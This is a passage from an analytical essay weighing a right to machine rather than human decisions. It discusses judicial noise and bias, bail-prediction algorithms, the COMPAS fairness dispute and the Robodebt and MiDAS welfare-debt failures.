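Lobel's six axes may conflict, and she doesn't say how to weight them. Woods illustrates the problem with a self-driving car that never goes above five miles an hour, which might be very safe but which nobody would use. For bail decisions, there are several reasonable definitions of fairness, and a tool that satisfies one may violate another. He concludes that if people don't want to be explicit about their goal, "an algorithm is the wrong choice".

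Performance is hard to measure even on the roads, where it is fairly clear what counts as a crash. Woods compares Tesla's figure of one accident per 3.34 million miles, for cars with semi-autonomous features switched on, with a national average of one crash per 492,000 miles. But those Teslas had people at the wheel, and drivers tend to use such features on motorways, where crashes are less frequent per mile. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how a machine would do alone on all roads. Woods himself warns that partial automation may be less safe than a human driver.

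The comparison is even harder if the machine and the judge are in effect deciding different things. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions often rely too much on quantifiable data and leave out qualitative information, which changes the nature of the decision. A risk score might use the woman's scans and work history well but take no account of how she describes a bad day. This objection has less force against a language model, which can read her description. But if the agency tests the model only against later employment records, the model may score better by ignoring that description.

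Woods reasonably replies that judges face the same trade-offs and settle them case by case, on impression. Designing an algorithm at least forces people to discuss what they want. Supporters could also avoid having to weigh the axes against each other by limiting the right to machines that do at least as well as people on every axis and better on at least one. Few systems would pass this test, but withholding one that did would be hard to justify.

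Someone would still have to run the comparison. The agency may save money by automating, and a supplier wants to sell its product. Woods accepts that such commercial interests are a good reason for caution. Lobel says her proposal would need better methods for comparing people with machines and for monitoring them afterwards, and far more active public oversight.

### Planes, scans and disability hearings

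Lobel's most striking examples come from outside the law. Airlines rely on autopilot in harsh weather, and international rules let planes fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is on. She also points to systems that diagnose some skin cancers, breast cancers and retinal diseases more accurately than doctors.

The results of these tasks are much easier to check than the result of a disability hearing. An altimeter shows whether the autopilot is holding its height, and a biopsy can show whether a cancer diagnosis was right, but no instrument shows how much pain should excuse someone from work. The people involved also share more interests. Everyone on a plane wants it to land safely, whereas a landlord and a tenant disputing a deposit want opposite rulings, and the loser has to accept the result.

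Aviation is also a doubtful precedent for keeping people out of decisions. Lobel describes the altitude rules as "humans-out-of-the-loop", but pilots remain in the cockpit and can take back control. Woods says that the combination of automation and human override contributed to the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. But the crew lost control of the plane after ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so barring them from intervening wouldn't have helped.

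Woods also describes situations in which full automation is safest, people working alone come second, and a mixture of the two is worst. If that were true of benefit decisions, an agency would have a reason to stop mixing the two. It could remove the judge, but if the machine wasn't yet fit to decide alone, it would have to remove the machine instead.

Several of Lobel's examples from public administration don't involve machine decisions. One is a study of tools that help caseworkers investigate child abuse and neglect, but the caseworkers still decide. Others concern software that drafts patent applications or makes government documents easier to search. These tools may well be worth having, but the examples don't show that a machine should make the final decision.

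Her best reply is that no test like a biopsy can confirm judges' rulings either. If nobody can check whether a disability ruling was correct, nobody can show that judges get it right, so the problem is no reason to prefer judges. This is fair, but it also means she can't show that the machine outperforms judges, and the duty she argues for depends on its doing so.

The duty is easier to defend when official records are enough to decide a case. Lobel endorses law professor Colleen Chien's proposal to automatically clear the criminal records of people already eligible under the law, so that the burden of clearing them no longer falls on those people. Norway already automates most tax decisions about individuals and more than 70% of applications to its state educational loan fund, according to research that Galetta and Hofmann cite. When the state already has the facts and the rule requires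 no judgment, an applicant can reasonably object to waiting for an official to confirm the result.

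## How inconsistent and biased are human judges and officials?

Nobody can mark most rulings by judges and officials right or wrong, so researchers usually measure noise, the variation between judges deciding similar cases. They can give many judges the same file and compare the decisions, or study a court that assigns cases at random. Over several hundred cases, each judge in such a court should receive roughly the same mix, so large differences in how often they rule for the applicant probably come from the judges themselves.

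Both methods have weaknesses. Judges who decide a test file know that nobody will go to prison because of it. Court records come from real decisions, but grant rates show only part of the noise. If one judge grants 90% of claims and another grants 20% of similar claims, they would disagree about at least 70 of every 100 claims. But two judges who each grant 50% would have the same grant rate even though they could disagree about every claim.

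### How bias and noise add up

Statisticians often score a set of decisions by its mean squared error. They take the gap between each decision and the correct one, square it, and average the squares. The total splits exactly into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias here is the average gap between the decisions and the correct answer. Noise is the standard deviation of the decisions, or how widely they scatter around their average.

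Suppose the correct sentence for a robbery is 5 years, and five judges give 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 years. These average 5, so the judges' bias is 0. Their squared errors are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, which average 2, and all of that is noise. A machine that always gives 6 years has no noise and a bias of 1, so its average squared error is 1, half that of the judges. But the machine gives every defendant an extra year, while only two of the five judges give too long a sentence. Squaring the errors counts a year too many and a year too few as equally bad, which criminal law generally does not.

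The machine's mistake would be easy to correct by taking a year off every sentence, but only if somebody knew that the right sentence was 5 years. A researcher who saw only the sentences could tell that the judges were noisy, but could not detect the machine's bias from its identical sentences.

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein based their book *Noise* (2021) on this identity. They argue that organisations worry about bias and overlook noise, although both add to error in the same way. Mistakes in opposite directions don't cancel out, because a man who serves two years too many gains nothing when another serves two years too few.

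### Fifty judges and the same files

In 1974 the federal trial judges of New York, Connecticut and Vermont tested their own sentencing. *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) describes how 50 judges each received about 30 presentence reports, the files that probation officers prepare for sentencing. Twenty of the reports were from real cases with the names and places altered, and the organisers picked cases that judges wouldn't find unusual.

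In an extortion case, the sentences ranged from 3 years in prison to 20 years plus a $65,000 fine. Twelve judges gave 15 years or more and another twelve gave 8 years or less, so the disagreement wasn't limited to one or two outliers. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the defendant should go to prison. That disagreement remained in 12 cases even after excluding the five harshest and five most lenient sentences in each.

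Parole would have reduced some of this disparity. In the extortion case, the time before the defendant could first seek release ranged from one year to six years and eight months. The judges may also have taken less care than they would with a real defendant. Partridge and Eldridge thought this could have exaggerated the spread, though probably not by much, because judges with more than five years on the bench disagreed about as widely over familiar kinds of crime. In real cases, differences between probation officers' reports would add noise that the experiment left out.

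Almost all the judges were relatively severe in some cases and relatively lenient in others, and the researchers found no pattern that explained it. So a court couldn't have solved the problem by identifying its strictest judges and talking to them. For the same reason, comparisons of average sentences or grant rates can miss a lot of inconsistency.

The study is more than fifty years old and predates federal sentencing guidelines. It is good evidence of what judges did with almost no guidance, but it can't show how much judges disagree now.

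### The luck of the draw

In *Refugee Roulette*, Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) studied 140,000 asylum decisions by 225 US immigration judges, along with records from asylum officers and appeals. They compared applicants of the same nationality in the same court. In Miami, a Colombian had a 5% chance of asylum before one judge and an 88% chance before another. Half of the Miami judges had a grant rate for Colombians more than 50% above or below the court's average. Rates also varied among asylum officers, ranging from 0% to 68% for Chinese applicants in one regional office.

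TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) gives newer figures from a nonprofit research group, covering six years of decisions up to August 2025. Grant rates ranged from 4.8% to 97.1% among judges in San Francisco and from 2.6% to 92.4% in New York. These comparisons are cruder than the Colombian one, because they mix nationalities and some judges may hear more cases from detained applicants or people without lawyers. Still, the New York range was similar in 2007, when TRAC found refusal rates from 9.5% to 91.6%.

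The average denial rate has since risen sharply, reaching 94% of asylum cases in June 2026, according to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026). Over two fiscal years, 279 immigration judges were fired or resigned, equal to about 38% of the bench at the end of the Biden administration's last full year. Denials also rose among judges who stayed. Of the 130 who decided asylum cases throughout 2021 to 2026, three-quarters denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021, and the average increase was 33 percentage points.

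If every judge refused 94% of applicants, any two of them could disagree about at most 12 cases in 100. That would be far more consistent than Miami in 2007, but it would be more accurate only if the extra people refused had no right to asylum. Documented's *Trump Admin Fired NYC Immigration Judges With the Highest Asylum Grant Rates* describes one way that decisions can become more uniform. Firing only the judges who grant asylum most often reduces noise, but it also lowers the average grant rate and so may add bias. EOIR (2026), the agency that runs the immigration courts, says its new judges are committed to hearing cases "fairly, expeditiously, and uniformly", but uniform decisions are not necessarily fair, since a court that refused everyone would be perfectly uniform.

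A disability claimant's chances also depend on which judge hears the case. The most careful comparison is *Social Security Disability* (2017), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO analyzed 3.3 million hearing decisions from 2007 to 2015, using a statistical model to hold constant the claimant's age, impairment and work history, the hearing office and other factors. It estimated that a judge at the 5th percentile for granting claims would grant a typical claim 42% of the time, and one at the 95th percentile would grant it 88% of the time. The middle half of judges spanned 20 percentage points. The data had no measure of how severe each person's impairment was, but the Social Security Administration generally assigns cases to judges at random, so it is unlikely that strict judges got weaker claims.

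The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (2025) gives more recent figures. In fiscal year 2023, judges with substantial caseloads allowed 57% of claims on average, but individual rates ranged from 6% to 95%. In one hearing office, one judge allowed 91% of claims and another allowed 21%. If those two judges received similar cases, they would have decided at least 70 of every 100 differently. If each claim also has one right answer, one judge would have been wrong in each disagreement, so their error rates must average at least 35%.

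Chance accounts for some of any such range. Chronicle Legal's *ALJ Approval Rates & Judge Statistics*, a company web page based on agency data, gives approval rates from 8.6% to 98.2% among 1,000 judges in the year to July 2026, but it includes judges with as few as 50 decisions. If all 1,000 had the same underlying approval rate and decided 50 cases each, chance alone would spread their results from roughly 35% to 80%, which is much narrower than the actual range.

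### Race and the judge's background

Some of the wide variation in grant rates in the *Refugee Roulette* data seems to depend on who the judge is. Female judges granted asylum in 54% of cases and male judges in 37%, according to *Asylum grant rates by judge's gender and previous work experience* (Pickens, 2019). Judges who had worked for non-governmental organisations granted it more often, and those who had worked for the government or the immigration authorities less often. These are simple averages, so some of the gap may reflect which courts the judges sat in, but an applicant's case shouldn't depend on the court or on the judge's gender or work history.

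Racial bias in sentencing is harder to establish, because the cases of Black and white defendants may differ in ways that the records don't capture. David Abrams, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan addressed this problem in *Do Judges Vary in Their Treatment of Race?* (2012) by using felony cases that a court in Chicago's Cook County assigned to judges at random. If all the judges treated race alike, the gap between Black and white imprisonment rates would differ from judge to judge only by chance. The gap in imprisonment rates varied more than that, but the gap in sentence length did not.

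A Black defendant's relative chance of prison depended partly on the judge. This variation doesn't show which judges were fair, or how biased they were on average. A judge who is strict about past convictions might produce a wider racial gap without considering race.

*Assessing Automated Administration* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) cites research by Marit Rehavi and Sonja Starr as evidence that judges' sentences vary with the defendant's race. But Rehavi and Starr traced much of the gap they found to prosecutors, whose choice of charge can require the judge to impose a minimum sentence. A machine that replaced only the judge would still be sentencing on the charges prosecutors chose.

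### What is left of the hungry judge

The best-known evidence that irrelevant factors influence judges is also among the weakest. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings on requests to Israeli parole boards, which worked in three sessions a day separated by a snack and a lunch. Prisoners won about 65% of the first cases in each session and almost none of the last. The researchers cautiously suggested that repeated decisions tire judges until they fall back on the easier option of refusing. Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, reports that writers on AI in law often cite the finding to answer worries about biased machines, but he thinks the effect is too doubtful to support that argument.

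One problem is that the order of the cases wasn't random. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings and learned that prisoners without a lawyer, who win parole less often anyway, usually went last in a session. Danziger and his colleagues replied that the decline remained after they accounted for legal representation. But Glöckner (2016) points out in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that they didn't report whether the decline was still as steep.

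Glöckner also found the effect implausibly large. It is more than twice the size psychologists conventionally call large. When 23 laboratories tried to reproduce mental depletion, they found an effect close to zero. He then simulated a judge who never tires and makes no mistakes, but avoids starting a long case just before a break. In the real data, favourable rulings averaged about 7.4 minutes and unfavourable ones about 5.2. With 5 minutes left in the simulated session, 46% of the unfavourable cases would still fit, but only 12% of the favourable ones. The judge therefore postpones many favourable cases, which then come first after the break. The simulation produced a curve much like the one from Israel.

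This simulation assumes that judges can roughly guess how long the next case will take, but Danziger's team say that the boards didn't know the case's details in advance. Glöckner could still simulate a fall of about 15 points without this assumption, because the original analysis left out the last 5% of cases in each session and because consecutive rulings tend to be similar.

Favourable rulings in the records did become rarer as a session went on. Hunger or tiredness may have contributed, since Glöckner showed only how the decline could arise without them. But there is no good reason to believe that they cut a prisoner's chances from 65% to nearly nothing. The differences between disability judges better support an argument for machine decisions, because they don't depend on when the judges ate.

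### Is the variation really error?

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein say that a person dealing with an institution expects the institution's decision but gets the decision of whichever employee happened to be free. They see the resulting variation as a lottery that nobody would have designed.

Officials who run such systems tend to reply that reasonable people disagree about hard cases. Staff at the disability agency told GAO that the variation wasn't surprising, given how complex appeals are and how independent judges are. The SSA Office of the Inspector General says the agency's Appeals Council found the decisions of even the 24 most extreme judges "generally accurate". It concludes that a very high or low rate doesn't by itself indicate error.

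The Appeals Council's finding shows only that the judges' rulings were defensible, not that they were correct. The council asks whether substantial evidence supports a decision and whether the judge made a legal error or abused their discretion. Two judges can reach opposite results on the same file and both pass that test. When another office in the agency looked more closely at 12 of the 24 judges, it found problems, including findings without enough evidence behind them.

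But the reply is partly right. The error formula works only if there is a single right answer, and in law there often isn't one. If any sentence from 4 to 6 years would be lawful in the robbery case, only the judges who gave 3 and 7 years made a mistake. The defendant who gets 6 years can still ask why he will serve two more than a man who did exactly the same thing. Having had a different judge is a poor reason, even if both judges were reasonable.

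Another defence of human variation is that judges respond to facts missing from the data, such as how a claimant moves or describes her pain. This may well explain why a judge grants one claim and refuses another that looks the same on paper. It is a much less convincing explanation of why one judge grants twice as many claims as a colleague drawing from the same pool. It can't explain the 1974 results, because every judge read the same pages. In *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions*, Dunn, Sagun and colleagues used machine learning to predict the outcomes of asylum cases and took their success as a further sign of unequal treatment. But some predictability is harmless, because conditions in an applicant's home country are relevant to the claim.

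Some variation may also be worth keeping while the law is unsettled. If judges differ openly about how much pain a person should work through, an appeal court or the legislature can see the disagreement and settle it. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein acknowledge the worry that strict rules could prevent values from changing when they should.

### Guidelines, training and panels

People can fix these problems without a machine. *Noise* recommends "decision hygiene", which includes setting clearer guidelines, breaking a judgment into parts and assessing each separately, and having several people decide independently before they combine their views.

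From 1987, federal sentencing guidelines in the United States confined judges to a narrow range in each case and limited departures from it, until the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005. According to TRAC's *Surprising Judge-to-Judge Variations*, the guidelines have "not been entirely successful" in curbing large differences between judges. The 1974 experiment suggests why such differences are difficult to curb. Ten of its files came in two versions that differed in a feature such as whether the defendant had pleaded guilty. The judges disagreed about how to treat some of these features, but settling those disagreements would have done little to narrow the overall spread of sentences.

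*Social Security Disability Reform and Implications for Employment* (Hoynes, Maestas and Strand, 2023) describes how, from 2010, the agency revised disability judges' training, gave them new decision-support tools and told them about their common errors. Around that time, the share of claims allowed at hearings fell by 22 percentage points. According to GAO, the gap between strict and lenient judges for a typical claim narrowed from 50 points in 2007 to 45 in 2015, but it couldn't tell whether the change was statistically significant. A programme meant to make decisions more consistent may have coincided mostly with a change in the average allowance rate. That would be an improvement if judges had been too generous before, but neither figure shows whether they had been.

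Panels are more promising in theory. In a large pool of judges whose sentences vary as much as those of the five in the robbery example, averaging three independent sentences divides noise² by three, from 2 to about 0.67. That is below the machine's error of 1, and unlike the machine, the panel doesn't add a year to the average sentence. But real judges share some biases, which averaging doesn't remove.

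Panels also help less when the decision is yes or no and the case is close. If 80% of judges would grant a claim, the claimant's chance rises from 80% with one judge to about 90% with a majority of three. If 60% would grant it, her chance rises only to about 65%, so the outcome still depends heavily on which judges she is assigned. Panels would also require more judges, and claimants already wait months for one.

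In Brooklyn's federal court, a judge had to discuss each sentence with two colleagues before passing it. Partridge and Eldridge presumed that this made the actual sentences more similar. But the Brooklyn judges still differed widely when they sentenced the test files alone, so they hadn't learned a common approach from years of consultation.

*Refugee Roulette* rejected quotas for asylum grants and called for better training and stronger, more independent appeals. In a response that appears in Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*, immigration-law scholar Stephen Legomsky warned against drastic remedies and thought we might have to live with some inconsistency.

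Coglianese and Lai object that training and supervising large numbers of people can be expensive, ineffective or both. A single algorithm could apply the same approach across the country. This is persuasive for coded rules, though a language model may give different answers to the same question. They also write that human failings "almost singlehandedly" make the case for using AI in government. That goes too far, because a list of human failings doesn't show whether machines have fewer. Their advice to administrators is more careful. They recommend finding out whether a particular tool does better at a particular task.

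The disability claimant can fairly complain that her result depends on which judge she draws. But that complaint does not entitle her to a machine rather than clearer guidelines, a panel or a second opinion whenever an unusually strict judge refuses a claim. Consistency would also leave some claimants worse off. If 40% of judges would grant her claim, random assignment gives her a 40% chance, while a machine that always ruled as most judges would rule would certainly refuse her.

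## Do statistical tools predict better than judges?

Bail decisions are the best-studied comparison of machines and judges, because court records often show whether a decision turned out well. Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The judge is supposed to consider only what the defendant would do if released, not whether the defendant is guilty. In most places that means predicting both missed court dates and new crimes, but New York law told judges to consider only missed court dates.

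In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used simulations to estimate that an algorithm could have cut missed court dates in New York City by 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by 41.9% without more missed dates. The study's abstract describes these as effects on crime, but in the New York data "crime" means failing to appear in court.

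### How the comparison worked

In a 2017 working paper, Kleinberg and colleagues used records of arrests in the city from November 2008 to November 2013, of which 758,027 had led to a decision on whether to release the defendant. They set aside about 200,000 of these cases for a final check and split the rest at random, using 80% to train a model and 20% to test it. The model used the current charge and the defendant's age and criminal record, including earlier missed court dates, but not race.

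The model was a series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. It was trained on released defendants, since only they could miss a court date, and then estimated the probability of a missed date for every defendant in the test set. These probabilities were well calibrated for defendants whom judges had released, but the model was only moderately good at ranking those defendants by risk. Given one who had missed court and one who hadn't, it assigned the higher risk to the one who had missed court about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

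A statistical tool that is only moderately accurate can still predict better than judges. Judges released almost half of the defendants whom a model put in the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released missed a court date, compared with 15% of released defendants overall. The judges may have recognised the risk and thought jail too harsh, so these figures don't prove that they misjudged it.

### Defendants whom nobody released

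Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if a judge had released them. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because judges' decisions determine which cases have a known outcome. Suppose judges can see gang tattoos, which the records leave out, and jail every young defendant who has one. Outcomes would then be known only for young defendants without tattoos. A model trained on those outcomes might rate young defendants as safe in general and recommend releasing the tattooed ones too.

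Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoided this problem by comparing strict and lenient judges. Within a given courthouse, month and day of the week, defendants went to whichever judge was working, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of them. The next fifth jailed 6.6 more defendants per 100. If they had chosen those extra defendants in order of predicted risk, all of them would have come from the riskiest 12%, but only a third did.

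The researchers then simulated jailing the riskiest of the people whom the lenient judges had released, until the jailing rate matched that of the stricter judges. Missed court dates fell by 20.1%, compared with only 9.9% under the stricter judges. This test doesn't require guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved, because it only moves people from release to jail.

This approach assumes that the lenient judges weren't unusually good at spotting warning signs outside the records. The researchers checked this by training a model only on defendants released by lenient judges, and found that it also predicted accurately for those released by stricter judges. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that the approach relies on cases where people disagree. If every judge jails a certain kind of defendant, the data can't show how such defendants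 behave after release.

The headline estimates need a stronger assumption, because the algorithm would also release some people whom judges had jailed. The researchers assumed that these people would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded characteristics, but unrecorded factors like the tattoos could make that wrong. They therefore tested a worst case in which everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed court if released. About 58% of the estimated reduction in missed court dates remained, and 44% of the estimated reduction in jailing.

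A second simulation used 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties. The gains were smaller, at 18.8% less crime (which here included new arrests) or 24.5% fewer people in jail.

Both simulations assumed that judges would follow every recommendation. The researchers had a decision aid in mind and didn't expect full compliance. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) report in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that human decision-makers frequently override such tools. The assumption is reasonable when a machine decides the case, since no judge chooses whether to follow the prediction.

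How much defendants gain from better predictions depends largely on how the state uses them. Out of every 1,000 defendants, New York's judges jailed 264, and 113 missed court. An algorithm that jailed the same number would reduce missed court dates to about 85, but defendants as a group would be just as likely to go to jail. If it allowed 113 missed dates, it would jail only about 154. A right to a machine decision at bail would therefore do little for defendants in general unless the law also controlled the risk cut-off for jailing them.

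### What the judges were getting wrong

Kleinberg and colleagues trained another model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. Its predictions reflected the judges' usual priorities but left out their departures from those priorities in particular cases. It did better than the judges, reducing missed court dates by 13.4% at the stricter jailing rate described above, compared with their 9.9%. Models that each imitated a single judge also did better than the real judges.

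New York's judges could see how defendants behaved and what they were wearing, but what they inferred from this seems to have made their predictions worse on average. This weakens the defence that inconsistent judges are responding to details missing from the file.

Judges may have made some of the apparent mistakes to protect themselves. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 50% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that they shielded judges from blame if a released defendant was later arrested for violence. If so, judges without that protection may jail people they consider fairly safe. A machine has no such motive, but the officials who choose its cut-off also have reputations to protect.

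### The dispute over COMPAS

The New York algorithm was a research model, but courts have consulted COMPAS, the commercial tool at issue in *Loomis*, for more than a million defendants. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, with arrests over the following two years. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reported that among people with no new arrest, the tool had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who were arrested again, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

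The tool's maker, Northpointe, later renamed Equivant, denied that this showed bias. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* says the scores were "equally accurate" for both groups. The company wanted to compare people with the same rating, because a court reading a score doesn't yet know who will reoffend. ProPublica itself found that 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants rated medium or high risk reoffended. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016), in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also concluded that ProPublica had failed to show racial bias, but ProPublica stood by its findings.

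Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had made a mistake in processing its data, and that the two-year reoffending rate should have been 36.2% instead of 45.1%. The correction left overall accuracy at about 65% and barely changed the false-positive and false-negative rates, so the racial gap that ProPublica reported remained. But if only 36% of defendants reoffended, someone who called everyone low risk would have been right about 64% of the time without identifying a single reoffender. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a tool's usefulness, and a figure like 65% is weak evidence that a tool predicts well.

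*Psychological AI* reports that COMPAS predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid published that finding in 2018, along with evidence that a simple formula based on age and previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS. Because the online workers weren't judges, the comparison doesn't show that judges predict as well as COMPAS. The results do suggest that courts have little to gain from a secret commercial formula. In the New York study, too, an older and simpler statistical method achieved about four-fifths of the more complex model's gains.

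### Why the two sides could both be right

ProPublica measured the share of people who didn't reoffend whom the tool had flagged, while the company measured the share of flagged people who reoffended. If two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool generally can't produce equal results for them on both measures.

A hypothetical score rates people in two groups as high or low risk. In both groups, 60% of people rated high and 20% of those rated low reoffend, so the score is calibrated for each group.

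| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 400 | 300 |
| High rating | 500 | 250 |
| High rating, reoffend | 300 | 150 |
| Low rating | 500 | 750 |
| Low rating, reoffend | 100 | 150 |
| False-positive rate | 200 of 600 (33%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |
| False-negative rate | 100 of 400 (25%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

More people in Group A have a high rating because more of them reoffend. But 40% of people with high ratings don't reoffend, so Group A also has more false positives. Because Group A has fewer non-reoffenders, a larger share of them have a high rating.

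The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let p be the share of the group that reoffends, v the share of people with high ratings who do, and m the false-negative rate. The score correctly flags a fraction p(1 − m) of the group. For each correct flag, there are (1 − v)/v wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the share who don't reoffend gives:

false-positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × (1 − m)

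If v and m are the same for two groups but p differs, the false-positive rates must differ unless the score never flags anyone wrongly. Huq cites mathematical proofs of this kind of conflict, including one by Manish Raghavan and two members of the bail study's team, Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan.

A court could equalise the false-positive rates by using a separate cut-off for each race, but it would then jail some people and release others with the same predicted risk. Judges face the same conflict, because the formula applies to anyone who sorts people into two categories and sometimes makes mistakes.

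The difference in reoffending rates may be misleading. ProPublica measured reoffending by new arrests, but police don't detect every crime or arrest everyone they could. If they arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a score calibrated to arrests will overstate Black defendants' risk of committing crimes. This is less of a problem for missed court dates because the court records them itself.

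Later research has found racial disparities at bail even after correcting for selective labels. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) compared Black and white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Differences in how an algorithm treated these defendants accounted for 77% of the racial gap in its release recommendations.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' study, Black and Hispanic defendants made up 90.1% of the people the algorithm would jail and 88.9% of those judges jailed. The researchers could remove this increase with almost no loss of performance. But matching the judges' percentage doesn't show that either the judges or the algorithm treated equally risky people alike.

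### Decisions that aren't predictions

Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail because the law reduces it to a prediction. They warn against drawing the same conclusion about sentencing, where a judge also considers deterrence, retribution and remorse, so a tool might predict reoffending better than the judge and still produce worse sentences.

A trial usually has to establish what happened. A model trained on old verdicts would only predict what juries would decide, including their mistakes. In many negligence cases, nobody disputes what a driver did, only whether it was careless. No later event settles that question, whereas a bail prediction can be checked by whether the released defendant returns to court.

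Even a measurable outcome can be the wrong one to predict. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness and machine learning, describes a health-care system that used predicted costs to choose patients for extra help. Black patients had lower costs than equally sick patients of other races, so the algorithm underestimated their needs, and predicting costs more accurately wouldn't have solved the problem.

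Predictions in disability claims have a selective-labels problem too. The agency can see what refused claimants later earn, but not what successful ones would have earned without the benefit. Since the agency generally assigns hearings at random, researchers could adapt the bail study's method to compare strict and generous judges, and might learn which claimants would find work if refused. But a woman who took a warehouse job in severe pain because she had no other income would count as able to work, even if she met the legal definition of disability.

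### Judged by what other people did

A defendant may intend to attend his court dates and still get a high risk score because people with similar records missed theirs. He may feel that the state has judged him as a member of a group instead of as an individual.

Huq replies that this is hard to avoid. Human judgment also relies on generalisations, and designers can give a machine detailed information about the person. The textbook chapter makes a similar point about car insurance. A careful driver with a red sports car may resent paying more because other people crash theirs. She can install a device that records how she drives, but the insurer interprets the recordings by comparing them with those of other drivers. On this view, her real complaint is that the insurer ignored relevant information.

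Huq sees no obvious objection to using group statistics for predictions. He notes that governments already rely on population-wide evidence when they require seatbelts or vaccinations. But those rules apply to everyone, while courts use risk scores to jail particular people. A jailed defendant also has no chance to prove the prediction wrong by turning up for court.

Huq accepts that blaming someone for a past act raises a different problem. He adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, in which a laptop screen is blue 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, can reasonably bet that it is blue now. A friend looking at the screen has a different kind of evidence, because what she sees would normally change if the screen did. Likewise, a witness's account of a burglary depends on what happened in a way that the burglary rate for men of the defendant's age does not.

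Convicting people on group statistics would weaken deterrence, because obeying the law would do less to protect anyone from punishment. Huq answers that deterrence is the state's interest and gives individuals no grounds for complaint. He adds that governments mostly use machine learning for predictions, and that machines can use individual evidence too. The last two points are fair, but the first is unconvincing, because people have a strong personal interest in being able to avoid prison by obeying the law.

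## When automated decisions go wrong, does human review put them right?

Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands each used software to look for people who had received too much public money, and each wrongly pursued at least tens of thousands of people. In all three places, people could ask an official or a tribunal to review the decision, so these cases show what human review achieved.

### Robodebt's averaged incomes

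Many Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. From 2015, a scheme that became known as Robodebt compared the earnings people had reported with their annual pay in tax records. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an official investigation of six people linked to the scheme, describes how the software spread a person's annual pay evenly over the year's fortnights and compared the average with each fortnightly report. If the average was higher, the person had to show that the report was right. Anyone who couldn't do so received a demand for repayment.

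Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of full-time work, then claims a benefit for the other 13 and correctly reports no income. Averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she seems to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits, although she owes nothing. The social policy scholar Peter Whiteford noted in Austaxpolicy that the method was especially unsuitable for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

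The Robodebt scheme raised 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people, according to *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026). Critics were publicly attacking its use of income averaging by the end of 2016, and the department paused the scheme in January 2017. But that April the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, found that the scheme complied with the law. It resumed and lasted until November 2019. By then the government's Solicitor-General had advised that parts of the averaging broke social security law, and a Federal Court case that month confirmed that the scheme was unlawful. The government later cancelled the debts and repaid what it had collected.

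The software calculated correctly, but the people who chose the calculation were at fault. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official, Mark Withnell, intentionally misled staff in another department who were helping to prepare the proposal for cabinet. It found that another, Serena Wilson, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four people it investigated of corrupt conduct. The Ombudsman's investigation was a human review of the entire scheme, and it probably failed partly because Wilson misled the reviewers.

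### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS in October 2013. Federal judge David Lawson described how it worked in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (E.D. Mich. 2020). When a claim didn't match an employer's records, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. If she didn't answer within 10 or 14 days, it recorded intentional fraud. It did the same if she picked certain multiple-choice answers, even if she also indicated that any false information was unintentional. The program had no way to distinguish a lie from an honest mistake. MiDAS then demanded the overpayment plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and the agency could take the money from tax refunds and wages.

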